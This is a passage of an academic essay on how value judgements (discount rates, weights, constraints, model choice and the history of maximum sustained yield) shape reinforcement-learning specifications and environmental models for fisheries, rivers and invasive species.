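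The economist Partha Dasgupta agreed with the Review that future people's well-being should count about as much as our own, and treated η as a separate ethical question (Dasgupta (2006)). Stern (2013) later replied in *Economics and Politics* that ethical principles give little support to "discrimination by date of birth", and that critics had overlooked problems with market information and the size of the possible damage. The point about markets seems strong, because interest rates reflect how living people trade their own money over time, and the unborn can't take part. But Nordhaus's third run is a good reason not to treat a low δ as the whole moral argument. Someone who cares about inequality between generations has to ask which generation will be poorer, and that depends on a forecast of growth.

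People can also choose the same rate for different moral reasons. For *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) asked philosophers the questions that an earlier survey had put to economists. The average recommended rate was 2.27 per cent in both groups, although only 11 philosophers were willing to name one. The median philosopher chose a lower δ than the median economist (0.075 against 0.5 per cent) and a higher η (1.25 against 1). In an updated DICE model, these differences nearly cancelled out, and the two groups' carbon prices were within 4 per cent of each other.

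For ordinary projects, HM Treasury tells British officials to use a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, falling to 3 per cent after 30 years and 2.5 per cent after 75, and to stop counting costs and benefits after 125 years. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks the 3.5 per cent into 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growth and 1 for a further risk allowance. Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* reports complaints that the rate "unfairly undermines" schemes whose benefits come late. The Treasury commissioned an independent review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026).

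A developer can't copy such a rate directly into an RL program. The usual algorithms use one fixed discount factor, so they can't follow a rate that falls after 30 years unless someone adds the date to the state. The growth part of the rate also applies only when the reward is measured in money. If the reward measures well-being, only δ belongs in the discount factor.

The economists' dispute over the discount rate makes little difference to the best stock of a fast-growing fish, but a large difference for a slow-growing one. With $r = 0.4$ and no value placed on living fish, the best stock is 48 at Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent and 44 at 5 per cent, which Nordhaus uses as an illustrative return on capital. With $r = 0.05$, the best stock is 36 at the lower rate and zero at the higher one.

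### Weights and limits

Nordhaus also asked why anyone who wants to prevent dangerous warming should use the discount rate when they could simply set a limit on warming. The same choice arises in any specification with more than one aim. The developer can add the aims together using weights, such as $w$ in the fishery, or maximise one within limits on the others.

The weights in a reward determine how much of one objective to give up for another, but people don't always choose them on that basis. *Mathematical and computational approaches for stochastic control of river environment and ecology* (2020) models dam operation with a penalty for letting the reservoir get too empty or too full, and sets the weights "to balance each term". That is reasonable when demonstrating a numerical method, but if an operator used the result, the trade-off between water users would depend on whichever weights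 made the terms similar in size.

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose one release schedule scores 10 for power and 0 for fish, another scores 0 for power and 10 for fish, and a third scores 4 for each. If the two weights add up to 1, the third schedule always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. One remedy is to first apply a *utility function*, which converts each outcome into a score for how much people value it. If that function is the square root and the weights are equal, the compromise scores 2 and the other two schedules score about 1.6.

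The alternative is a *hard constraint*, a limit that the policy may never break. In the fishery with no discounting, a rule that the stock must stay at 60 or above gives a yearly harvest of 9.6. A weight of $w = 0.08$ gives the same stock, so the limit implies a weight even though nobody stated one. The two give different stocks when the biology changes. If $r$ turns out to be 0.2, the limit still gives a stock of 60, but the weight gives 70.

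A random run of bad years can push a fish stock below any limit even without fishing, so a *chance constraint* limits only the probability of a bad outcome.

### Tamarisk and the price of a species

Tamarisk, a tree from the Middle East, has invaded more than three million acres of the western United States, where it takes water from native plants and reduces biodiversity (Taleghan, Hall and colleagues, in *Efficient Sampling for Simulator-Defined MDPs*). The computer scientist Tom Dietterich and his colleagues at Oregon State University studied how best to control it. They modeled a river as a chain of segments with slots for plants. Each slot is empty or holds either a native plant or a tamarisk. The program can remove tamarisk, plant native species or do nothing.

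In the version that became a standard test problem, the reward combines the cost of the work with penalties for the remaining tamarisk (*Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods*, 2025). An early formulation, in Crowley's *Managing Invasive Species*, also made the yearly budget a hard limit. It was easy to express the costs in dollars but harder to express the value of the native plants that way. In *Reflections on Environmental Decision Making*, Dietterich asks what the dollar value of an extinction could be.

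Programmers often avoid this by attaching a huge penalty to extinction. In *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs*, Taleghan and Dietterich (2018) object that a manager can't learn from this penalty how likely extinction is, or whether any policy can keep the risk down. They minimise the cost while holding the probability of extinction below a threshold. Dietterich's example of a threshold is a 1 per cent chance within 100 years, which people can debate without putting a price on a species.

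Inside the algorithm, however, a weight returns. To find a policy that respects the limit, the computer solves a series of ordinary problems with the reward

$$\lambda R_R - (1 - \lambda) R_C$$

where $R_R$ is the economic reward, $R_C$ counts catastrophes and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. It searches for the largest λ at which the risk is still acceptable. People choose the risk, and the computer works out the exchange rate.

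Taleghan and Dietterich tested the method on rivers with three segments and one or two slots in each. It almost always needed fewer simulated samples than the alternatives, which reduces computing effort but doesn't show how well the policies would work on a real river. Their decision to discount the risk as well as the money, by a factor of 0.95 per step, matters more for ethics. If a step is a year, an extinction that is certain to happen in year 100 counts as a risk of only 0.6 per cent, which would satisfy a 1 per cent limit. Leaving the risk undiscounted avoids this, but using different discount factors for money and extinction makes the problem much harder to solve in general.

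*Safety in Numbers* (Donovan, Bair and colleagues, 2019) calculated the price that such a limit implies for the humpback chub, an endangered fish in the Grand Canyon. Introduced rainbow trout eat young chub, and crews can be sent to remove the trout at $75,000 a trip. The study looked for the cheapest way to use these trips to keep the chub population above 4,000 for 20 years with 90 per cent confidence. It found that a manager who obeys this limit acts as if falling below 4,000 chub would cost $380 million.

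They suggest asking whether the chub's true value is clearly above or below this figure, which is easier than estimating it from scratch. They don't claim the figure is what the chub are worth. An earlier survey had found that American households valued a 1 per cent increase in chub at $1.75 per household, or over $200 million in total. Taken at face value, that estimate makes the limit look cheap.

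Donovan and colleagues cite a study or government document for most of the biological values in their parameter list, but they mark the population limit, the 90 per cent confidence and the discount factor of 0.97 as "Chosen". Raising the confidence by one percentage point adds only about $10,000 on average to the expected cost of control at typical population levels, so the choice of 90 per cent deserves an explanation. Some local Native American tribes, for whom the area is sacred, object to the removals, but the model's cost of $75,000 per trip does not account for their objection.

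### Objectives, rewards and shaping terms

The reward that somebody codes is a stand-in for the objective that people hold, so someone has to check how well it represents that objective. For example, people might want humanity to stay within safe environmental limits, but the reward in the World-Earth models, as Chapman and colleagues summarise it, is the distance from those limits. A program that maximises this distance will keep moving away from the limits long after everyone is safe, and it may give up other things to do so.

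RL researchers call extra rewards that speed up training, like the ones for captured chess pieces, *shaping terms*. To keep a fishery program from wiping out the stock early in training, a developer might give it a reward of 0.1 for every unit of fish still alive. If she forgets to remove this bonus, she has set $w$ to 0.1, which trains the program toward a stock of 62.5 instead of the maximum catch people had asked for. The code would look the same if she had added the bonus out of a moral commitment to living fish.

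There is a safe way to do it. She picks any score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising a state is, and pays only for changes in it:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a long run, each $\Phi$ that the program gains at one step is subtracted at the next, so the discounted total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total depends only on the starting state, so it cannot change which policy is best, though it can still affect which one the program finds, because training rarely reaches the optimum.

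### Whether one number is enough

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In 2021 he, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further and argued that maximising such a reward is enough to produce intelligence in general. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number is inadequate where objectives conflict, and that programs should keep a separate total for each objective, which is called multi-objective RL.

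Sutton's side can draw on a theorem from the 1940s. If a person can rank any two gambles, and her rankings meet a few consistency conditions, then each outcome can be assigned a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average. She may say that no money could compensate for losing the chub, but she still decides how many trips to remove trout she will pay for, and that decision reveals an exchange rate between money and chub.

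RL adds up rewards step by step, which makes some goals impossible to express. Suppose a manager decides each year whether to open the north bay and then whether to open the south bay. She is content to open both or close both, but objects to opening only one because that would treat the two villages differently. Let the rewards be $a$ or $b$ for opening or closing the north bay, and $c$ or $e$ for opening or closing the south. She needs both $a + c$ and $b + e$ to be larger than both $a + e$ and $b + c$. This is impossible because each pair of totals adds up to $a + b + c + e$. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind.

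She can still use a single number as the reward if she adds the north bay's decision to the state, so that the reward for the south bay can depend on it. This often works, and it means that what a reward can express depends on what the state contains.

Under a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome, the cheapest acceptable policy sometimes has to pick at random between two actions, because the cheaper one is slightly too risky and the safer one costs more than necessary. No ordinary reward can make such a policy the only optimal one, because when the state is fully observed, some policy without randomness always does at least as well. Taleghan and Dietterich excluded random policies anyway, since stakeholders find them confusing.

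For one person with steady preferences, a single number can do more than its critics suggest, but group preferences are harder to represent. If three stakeholders rank three fishing plans ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no set of scores for the plans can match all three majority preferences. In work on forest fires, Dietterich found that it can be easier to agree on policies than on reward functions. Homeowners and a timber company, for example, might accept the same plan for different reasons.

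### How a common-pool study codes fairness

A simple sum is a poor measure of fairness between people. If one plan gives two villages catches of 50 tonnes each and another gives them 100 and 20, the second has the higher total. If the developer instead rewards the smaller catch, or the product of the two, the first plan scores higher.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates fifty people who share overlapping pools of a resource. In each round, each person either contributes to their pools or contributes nothing. The contributions grow, and a planner shares them out. People tend to copy neighbours who do better, and anyone whose holdings fall too low can no longer contribute.

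Two familiar ideas of fairness worked badly. When the planner gave everyone in a pool an equal share, those who contributed nothing did best, others copied them, and resources fell to nearly zero. When it divided the pool in proportion to contributions, about half the people kept contributing, while the rest fell into permanent poverty. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything, rose to about 0.65.

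Oin and colleagues then trained an RL planner to choose the shares. On one type of network, almost everyone was contributing after 200 rounds and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. Yet the planner's reward was only the average amount of resources per person. Oin and colleagues included the Gini coefficient in the state and among the measures they used to judge the results, but not in the reward.

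Inequality fell, it seems, because simulated people who become too poor can't contribute, so protecting them raises the average. In a fishery where a few large boats could catch the whole quota, the same reward might give the planner no reason to keep a village fleet fishing.

Including the Gini coefficient in the reward would also need care. Under equal sharing, the coefficient fell to nearly zero on three of the four types of network because everyone was equally destitute. A reward based only on equality would not have penalized that outcome.

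The outcome also depended on which rules the planner imitated, not only on the reward. Oin and colleagues had it imitate hand-written sharing rules early in training, then removed the imitation for the second half. When the planner had the full set of rules to imitate, seven of eight training runs ended with more than 90 per cent of people contributing. With no rules to imitate, no run reached that level, and the average was 5 per cent. Imitating only the equal and proportional rules raised the average to 61 per cent. The most useful rule blended those two according to how much was in the pool, and it came from people who had already thought about how to share.

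## Epistemic and contextual values in environmental modelling

Chapman and colleagues hold that a specification reflects two kinds of value, epistemic and contextual. To check this, one has to distinguish the two kinds from each other and from things that aren't values, such as habit, a tight budget or old software.

### Longino's distinction

The philosopher Helen Longino drew a similar distinction in her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge* and called the first kind *constitutive* values. These come from the aims of science itself and supply the rules for good practice, whereas contextual values come from the society in which scientists work. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino remarks that hardly anyone worries about values like truth and honesty, but people do worry that social values, and to some extent practical ones, may enter scientific reasoning unnoticed.

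Contextual values affect what scientists choose to study. Longino makes the more contentious claim that they can also affect what scientists conclude, even when everyone does the work properly. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. Data often consist of correlations, while the hypotheses are about causes, and no rule of logic leads from one to the other. Scientists bridge the gap with background assumptions, so two scientists with different assumptions can treat the same data as evidence for different hypotheses without either breaking a rule.

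*The Global Repercussions of the 1947 Symposium on Fish Populations in Toronto* (Hubbard, 2018) describes a good example from early fisheries science. When catches of Pacific halibut fell, the American biologist William Thompson blamed overfishing. Governments shortened the season, catch rates rose, and many scientists concluded that he had been right. The Norwegian biologist Johan Hjort, who had found that the number of young fish surviving varies enormously from year to year, attributed poor catches to natural fluctuation or to fish migrating elsewhere. Falling catches were consistent with both explanations. Thompson was devoted to conservation, while Hjort saw it as his mission to expand and modernise Norway's fisheries. Their aims could have produced their assumptions without anyone falsifying data, though this history does not prove that they did.

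If assumptions do this much work, science might seem to be a matter of taste. Longino's answer is that other people have to catch what a single scientist can't see in her own thinking. She sets four conditions for a research community:

- it has public places for criticism
- its beliefs change in response to criticism
- it has shared standards to which critics can appeal
- it grants intellectual authority equally enough that agreement doesn't simply follow political or economic power

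She admits that these are ideals, especially the fourth, but critics can use them to judge actual practice. Adding more reviewers for a fishery simulator won't help much if every reviewer trained on that same simulator.

### Three modelling choices

Suppose a developer builds her simulator on a growth curve with two parameters instead of a model with twenty age classes. Her reason may be partly epistemic, since she has few data and a model with only two parameters to estimate is less likely to fit noise. She may also prefer the simple model because a fishing cooperative can follow and check it, which is a contextual value, and a rather democratic one. Or she may prefer it because it runs overnight on a laptop, which is only a matter of budget.

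She also gives the simulator yearly time steps, because the surveys are yearly and she has no way to check what the model does in between. Her own values hardly affect this choice. But some agency decided to survey once a year, probably because it sets quotas yearly and ship time is expensive. An agency that cared most about a three-week spawning season might have surveyed before and after it. A program with yearly steps can't learn to stop fishing for those three weeks. The time step may well reflect values, but they are the agency's, perhaps those of people who retired decades ago, and the phrase "values of the developer" is too narrow to cover them.

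Finally, she leaves subsistence fishers, who eat what they catch, out of the state. Suppose the stock is 10,000 tonnes, the survey is accurate to within 10 per cent, and the subsistence catch is 30 tonnes. Leaving out the subsistence catch makes no detectable difference to a forecast of the stock, so she has a respectable epistemic reason. But if 400 people live on that catch, each gets 75 kilograms a year, and a policy that sends trawlers into their waters could take most of it away without any sign of this in the results. She can't use accuracy to decide whether the model should be accurate about the stock or the village's catch, because that depends on what the model is for, and deciding what it is for is a contextual matter.

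Longino's distinction therefore seems to work better for classifying the reasons for choices than the choices themselves. A single line of code can have epistemic, contextual and practical reasons behind it, and nobody can tell from the code which of them was decisive.

Even a plain measure of accuracy can contain a decision of this sort. Hydrologists, who study how water moves through rivers and soils, commonly score their models with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

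$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t - \bar{Q})^2}$$

Here $Q_t$ is the measured flow on day $t$, $\hat{Q}_t$ the simulated flow and $\bar{Q}$ the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Squaring the errors gives large flows far more weight. A 10 per cent error in a flood flow of 100 cubic metres per second adds 100 to the numerator, while a 50 per cent error in a drought flow of 2 adds only 1. A modeller who tunes her model to this score will tend to sacrifice accuracy in droughts for accuracy in floods, which suits a town on the flood plain better than a farmer who pumps from the river in August.

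### Doubts about simplicity and scope

By 1996 Longino herself had come to question the line between the two kinds of value, doubting that those on the scientific side are only about truth. She compared a well-known list by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness) with one she had gathered from feminist writing about science. The second list also includes accuracy, but otherwise it favours novelty, a variety of basic entities, mutual influence over one-way control, usefulness for human needs, and research that spreads power instead of concentrating it. Longino argues that choosing between the lists is not an easy choice between truth and politics, because in some settings the values on Kuhn's list have political effects too.

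Longino's best example is the household, which economists often treat as a single actor whose interests are those of its head. This theory is simple in that it contains only one kind of thing. It also leaves out the separate interests of wives, children and elderly parents, and supports welfare rules that assume a family of this kind. If a rival theory, in which household members want different things, fits the data equally well, an economist can reject it for being less simple only if simpler theories are more likely to be true. Without grounds for that belief, she writes, "metaphysics and method" work "in the service of politics". A simulator that treats everyone who fishes as one fleet is simple in the same way and hides the same sort of conflict.

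Breadth of scope can also serve a social end. In *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, Pauly and Froese (2020) object to the common defence that the Antarctic krill fishery takes only about 0.3 per cent of the unfished weight of krill each year. That figure counts all the krill around Antarctica, including populations that are not fished. If the boats fished only a tenth of the krill, they would be taking 3 per cent of it. The 0.3 per cent figure is correct, but it understates the catch relative to the krill available to nearby penguins.

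Philosophers disagree about which values are epistemic. Bas van Fraassen counts only agreement with observations as a reason to believe a theory, and treats simplicity and similar virtues as reasons to use it. This keeps the distinction between epistemic and other values clear by no longer counting simplicity as epistemic. But it doesn't help a fishery manager much, since she wants to know what would happen under quotas that nobody has tried, and observations alone can't settle that. Daniel Steel argued in 2010 that a value is epistemic if it helps people reach the truth, either in itself or as a means in the circumstances. On this view, simplicity can be epistemic in some cases, such as when data are scarce.

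Steel's reply seems right, but it defends models with few parameters, while Longino objects to models with few kinds of people. A fishery model with separate village and trawler fleets may need no more fitted parameters than a model with one fleet, if both fleets' catches have been recorded. So a developer can't use the statistical case for simplicity to justify merging the fleets. Longino doesn't claim that simplicity always does harm. A standard's political effect doesn't show that it fails to track the truth, and she allows that there can be good reasons to rely on simplicity in a particular case. But she rejects the idea that calling a model simpler is enough to settle the argument in every case.

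### Why hydrologists use the models they use

Philosophers can show that values could shape a model, but showing that they did takes evidence, which is easy to misread. A hydrologist may use a model out of habit, because her supervisor used it, and would have used it whatever she thought about who should get the water. Her choice may also have made no difference to the result, just as very different harvest rules gave nearly the same total catch of walleye.

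In the largest study, *Legacy, Rather Than Adequacy, Drives the Selection of Hydrological Models*, Addor and Melsen (2019) asked whether hydrologists pick the model that suits the problem or the one they already know. They searched the abstracts of 1,529 papers from 1991 to 2018 for seven models that estimate river flow from rainfall. They assigned each paper to its first author's institute and identified the model that appeared most often in each institute's papers. Among institutes with at least five papers, that model accounted for 74 per cent of papers on average. The share was 94 per cent at Sweden's meteorological institute, 92 per cent at the University of Washington and 100 per cent at Lancaster University.

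Addor and Melsen compare the 74 per cent with 14 per cent, the share each program would have if institutes used all seven equally. That baseline is too low. One program, VIC, appears in a third of the abstracts, so always guessing VIC would be right far more than 14 per cent of the time. They also identified each institute's favourite afterwards, from the same papers. If an institute with five papers chose a program for each at random from the seven, its most-used program would still account for about 40 per cent of them on average. The attachment is real, though, because 74 per cent is well above 40, and the chance level would be lower for institutes with more papers.

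The evidence that hydrologists don't choose programs for their suitability is weaker. Addor and Melsen searched the abstracts for words such as "alpine", "drought" or "global" and found that hydrologists use most of the programs for nearly every kind of study. Five of the seven appear in both tropical and alpine studies. But most hydrologists study rivers in their own country, so their institute's location also indicates the conditions they study, such as snow in Sweden. Experience with a program also makes it more suitable, because a long-time user can quickly spot a suspicious result. Addor and Melsen concede that the two explanations are hard to separate, and they don't claim that anybody used an unsuitable model. They also cite a 2009 survey by Fleming of 45 people who use such models. The most common reason for choosing a model, given by 28 per cent, was that it captured the processes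 their project needed, while 21 per cent said it was standard in their organisation.

Modellers keep using familiar models because universities train students on the local program, and some of those students take it with them. Graduates of American universities, for example, helped to make VIC popular in China. Reviewers and funders are also more comfortable with familiar methods, which is partly why the Nash-Sutcliffe score is still used. Models that score well on it often behave unrealistically in other ways, but it lets hydrologists compare their results with everyone else's. An RL programmer who keeps a discount factor of 0.99 because it is the software's default is following convention in much the same way.

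Melsen (2022), in *It Takes a Village to Run a Model*, interviewed fourteen modellers at three institutes about how they had set up their models, and counted 83 different motivations. Most concerned the modeller or her team, and the most common was the experience of colleagues. Others were shortage of time, available resources and personal preference. Melsen concludes that a model's results depend on where and when somebody ran it. The sample is small, and, as Longino would expect, the interviews could not reveal assumptions the modellers had never noticed.

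Deitrick, Torhan and Grady address values more directly in *Investigating the Influence of Ethical and Epistemic Values on Decisions* (2021). They used an online survey and interviews to study people who had worked on models of the Chesapeake Bay watershed in the eastern United States. Governments there use such models to plan cuts in nutrient pollution and to judge how well the cuts are working. The study examined which ethical and epistemic values these people held and how those values influenced decisions during modelling. This is the right question for testing Chapman and colleagues' claim, but a survey of modellers can't show that a different decision would have led to different pollution targets. Showing that would require running the model under both decisions and comparing the results.

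Hydrologists have often compared models, and Addor and Melsen cite several comparisons in which the findings depended on the model. But two models usually differ in dozens of ways at once, so a comparison shows which did better and rarely why. Addor and Melsen recommend modular software, which lets a researcher swap one component, such as snow, without changing the rest. They recommend it to improve hydrology, but it would also be a good way to find out which choices in an RL simulator matter enough to debate.

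In their opinion paper *Reflecting and acting on the social aspects of modeling*, Remmers, ter Horst and colleagues (2025) go further than any of these findings, though they add no measurements. They argue that the social and political setting of hydrological modelling affects what a model can do and for whom, and they criticise modellers and their clients for treating models as neutral. Melsen is an author of this paper, the study of abstracts and the interview study, so much of the evidence comes from one small group of researchers. All of it is about water, and the respondents were not RL developers. The case for the influence of habit still looks solid, but showing that modellers' social values changed a result needs a different kind of evidence.

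### The history of maximum sustained yield

Historians have found some of that evidence in the archives of fisheries policy. In 1936 Japan proposed a scientific survey of the sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska. American fishermen were furious, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull argued that they had limited their catch to conserve the runs, which would be pointless if Japanese boats joined in. Oreskes and Finley (2007), in *A Historical Analysis of the Collapse of Pacific Groundfish*, found that this political argument became a scientific claim that the United States managed its fisheries for conservation, despite considerable evidence that it was overfishing the salmon.

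After the Second World War, the American government wanted to keep Japanese boats away from the salmon and keep its own tuna boats working off Latin America, where governments were claiming wider stretches of sea. In 1949 Wilbert Chapman, the State Department's first fisheries attaché, published a policy that suited both aims. Its goal was *maximum sustained yield*, now usually called maximum sustainable yield, which he defined as "the maximum production of food from the sea on a sustained basis". Pauly and Froese describe the bell-shaped curve he drew for it, with the amount of fishing along the bottom. The left side showed "inadequate" fishing, supposedly the condition of the tuna that Americans wanted to catch, and the right side showed "excessive" fishing, supposedly the condition of the salmon that Japan wanted. The policy cited no scientific papers, and nobody had yet published the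 formulas for calculating the maximum.

Finley and Oreskes (2013) subtitle their paper *Maximum sustained yield* "a policy disguised as science". According to the paper, the State Department feared that countries allowed to restrict fishing in their waters might go on to restrict the passage of warships. When Latin American governments pressed for an international conference on the resources of the sea, American officials had it moved to Europe to dilute the Latin American presence, and took control of the agenda. At the conference, held in Rome in 1955, the delegates adopted maximum sustained yield as the aim of fisheries management. They also agreed that conservation measures should apply when scientific evidence showed that fishing was harming a stock, or was likely to.

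Fisheries scientists accept much of this. Pauly and Froese call Wilbert Chapman's version a "rhetorical device" and his curve fake, but they argue that the science was sound anyway. The biologist Milner Schaefer published a proper model in 1954, with the same growth curve as the small fishery described earlier. In *Maximum Sustainable Yield*, Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace the idea back further, to Hjort and his colleagues, who had worked out by 1933 that growth peaks at about half the full population. Tsikliras and Froese also say that the 1949 policy rested largely on work by the British biologist Michael Graham, regardless of what it cited.

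Hubbard, a historian, thinks Finley's account blames Washington too much. The idea needed a receptive audience, and she finds one in a network of British, Scandinavian, Canadian and American scientists. At a meeting in Toronto in 1947, the Canadian biologist Archibald Huntsman pressed his colleagues to define overfishing, and they couldn't agree. He also compared old fish to full-grown trees, which add nothing more to the forest's value until somebody cuts them down. Hubbard thinks the meeting undermined scientists' confidence in conservation and helped prepare them for Rome.

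Much of the dispute over maximum sustainable yield goes away once its three claims are separated. The first is the biological claim that a stock can sustain its largest catch at some intermediate size. The other two are value judgements, that managers should aim for that catch and that fishing may continue until there is evidence of harm. Pauly and Froese mostly defend the first claim, while Oreskes and Finley's best evidence concerns the other two. A growth curve can be correct whatever a diplomat's motives, but its being correct doesn't establish that managers should maximise the catch. The two sides do disagree about biology on one point, because Oreskes and Finley call it an error to think that every fish population has a surplus that boats can safely take while scientists study it. Tsikliras and Froese defend the concept, but they strengthen this worry by reporting that scientists can't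 determine the maximum until fishing has already exceeded it.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea later wrote the goal into law. A 1995 UN agreement turned the maximum into a limit to stay below, at least for stocks that have recovered from overfishing. Pauly and Froese explain the change by noting that if managers aim exactly at the maximum, the stock will be below the intended size about half the time, even if they do their job well.

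### One stock, two verdicts

The archives show that contextual values shaped the choice of goal. The later history of the yield curve shows more plainly how the choice of model changes the result. Schaefer's curve peaks at 50 per cent of the unfished stock, while one that William Fox proposed in 1970 peaks at 37 per cent. A stock at 40 per cent of its unfished size is therefore too small under Schaefer's curve, and the quota has to come down, but under Fox's the same stock is slightly larger than necessary.

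In 1969, Pella and Tomlinson published a more flexible family of curves, with an extra parameter that moves the peak. One setting puts the peak at about 12 per cent. Pauly and Froese say that some managers and scientists had asked for this flexibility, and that a convenient setting can make a depleted stock look healthy. Supporters of the flexible curve had an epistemic argument, since it fitted the Pacific halibut records better than Schaefer's. Pauly and Froese answer that the better fit is misleading, because the large early catches came from a stock that fishing had not yet depleted, and catches that large couldn't last.

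This dispute between experts is ostensibly about accuracy, but it also decides whether boats stay in harbour. Pauly and Froese's evidence that agencies chose a curve for its convenience is weaker than their evidence that the curve mattered, and establishing the motive would require archives like those Oreskes and Finley used. Whatever the motive, the consequences can be severe. Many spawning gatherings of orange roughy, a fish that spawns around undersea mountains, collapsed after managers aimed for a stock at 30 to 40 per cent of its unfished size and counted separate populations as one.

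### The responsible modelling manifesto

In June 2020, when governments were relying on epidemic models to decide on lockdowns, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published the manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in *Nature*. They ask modellers to test how far their results depend on uncertain assumptions, and to resist adding detail that makes a model look more exact than it is. They also ask modellers to disclose a model's purpose and context, since modellers' choice of tools can reflect their interests. They warn that a precise number can do damage when it crowds out other considerations, and they ask modellers to say plainly what they don't know.

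In 2023, Saltelli and Monica Di Fiore followed with an edited book, *The Politics of Modelling*, which argues that models are in a "state of exception". Mathematics gives them authority and makes them look neutral, which is useful to politicians seeking a justification. Reviewers were interested but had criticisms. Melsen pointed out that the book overlooks earlier efforts to improve modelling, including a 1999 Dutch handbook of good practice, and pays too little attention to power struggles within projects that involve the public.

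The manifesto's first demand is the easiest to carry out. A developer can simulate her fishery with both Schaefer's curve and Fox's, and report that the advice reverses for a stock at 40 per cent. An honest developer would do this anyway, and it works equally well whether a modelling choice came from habit or politics. But such tests vary only what is already in the model, so a developer could vary every number in her simulator without discovering that 400 people down the coast were living on the fish.

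## Can a specification be value-neutral?

The fisheries archives show that values did shape one management goal. Chapman and colleagues make the stronger claim that values *necessarily* enter a specification, even when the developer has good data and no political aims. If they are right, no RL system for a fishery can meet the *value-free ideal*. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) states this ideal as the norm that scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements when making genuinely scientific choices. The ideal covers the steps between the data and the conclusion, so scientists may still study what they care about, and ethics may rule out some experiments.

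*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) explains the ideal's democratic purpose. Governments rely on scientific findings, so if scientists' moral opinions influence those findings, a handful of experts ends up setting goals that elected institutions should set. People who worry about RL developers gaining power over fisheries have much the same fear, but they disagree with defenders of the ideal about whether a developer can keep her values out of the specification.

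### The argument in four premises

Chapman and colleagues don't set out their reasoning step by step, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. The facts and the legal mandate usually permit several specifications.
2. These specifications recommend different actions.
3. The actions distribute benefits and risks differently.
4. Epistemic values alone do not single out one specification.

So the choice of a specification is partly normative, whether or not its maker notices.

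A law might tell an agency to manage a stock "sustainably". In the small fishery discussed earlier, stocks of 25, 50 and 62.5 units were each optimal under some reward and discount rate, and each could sustain its matching harvest indefinitely. All three specifications therefore satisfy the mandate, but they lead to different quotas. The smallest stock gives today's boat owners a large catch and later owners smaller annual catches, while the largest suits divers. To choose among them, the agency must judge what a living fish is worth and how much a catch in 2050 should count, and it cannot settle either question by surveying the fish.

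The four premises don't fully support the conclusion. Betz asks what moral assumption a scientist makes if she settles an open choice by rolling a die, and it is hard to name one. It is also hard to name one for a developer who keeps the software's default discount factor, and the premises don't show that she acted on her values.

Betz thinks the philosopher Heather Douglas has a version of the argument that avoids this problem. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* adds the premise that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for considering the foreseeable harm their mistakes could do. This general responsibility is why reckless driving is an offence. With that premise added, the choice of a specification is normative because there are moral reasons for and against it, which the developer can weigh or neglect. Those reasons apply even if the specification does not *reflect*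 her values, to use Chapman and colleagues' term.

### Can officials set the ends?

The classic objection to premise 1 comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) argues that researchers can work out whether a means will achieve a given end, what side effects it will have, and which other things people value will have to be given up for that end. They can also check whether someone's goals are consistent, but "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do". On this view, officials choose the reward and the discount rate, and the developer translates their choice into code.

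If the law were detailed enough, premise 1 would fail. A statute that required an agency to maximise the average yearly catch in tonnes over all future years would settle both the reward and the discounting, so any value judgement in them would be the legislature's.

Few mandates are that detailed. The word "sustainable" doesn't specify which populations to count separately, how small a chance of collapse is small enough, or who should get the fish. If no official answers these questions, the developer answers them by writing the code. Weber himself didn't think the goals of public policy were usually settled. He called it an illusion that people agree on the goal in matters such as poor relief and factory inspection and argue only about the means. In broader questions of social policy, he thought, even the appearance of agreement disappeared.

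He also warned against treating a compromise as scientific, since the middle course is no truer than the ideals of the most extreme party. A developer who gives catch and conservation equal weights because that seems neutral is making this mistake. The weights also have no definite meaning until she decides how many tonnes of fish count as much as a given number of birds.

Hammersley (2017) argues that Weber's position is more sophisticated than its critics allow, and mostly sound. Much of it holds up as advice about how to work. Whenever the developer finds a gap in the mandate, she can go back to the officials, explain the downsides of each way of filling it, and let them choose.

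Officials can decide only about the gaps the developer notices and brings to them. Douglas considers a similar arrangement for laboratory research, in which outsiders would weigh the social consequences on the scientists' behalf. She rejects it because the outsiders would have to be involved while the research was under way, and the burden of their oversight would outweigh its benefits. The burden is probably lighter for a fishery model, whose developer could meet officials several times before each season. Even so, officials won't have time to review every line of a simulator, so someone has to choose which questions are worth their time.

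### When the specifications agree

A developer can test premise 2 by running several specifications and comparing the results. If every specification leads to the same action, the argument does not apply to that decision.

Suppose the manager of the small fishery decides only whether to open the season, and opens it when the stock is above the best level under her specification. With a stock of 80 units she would open it under any of the three specifications, and with 20 she would close it. The specifications lead to different decisions only when the stock is between 25 and 62.5 units. In a year with 80 units she doesn't need to know what a living fish is worth, and two officials who disagree about that can sign the same order. Something like this happened when philosophers and economists recommended similar carbon prices from different ethical starting points.

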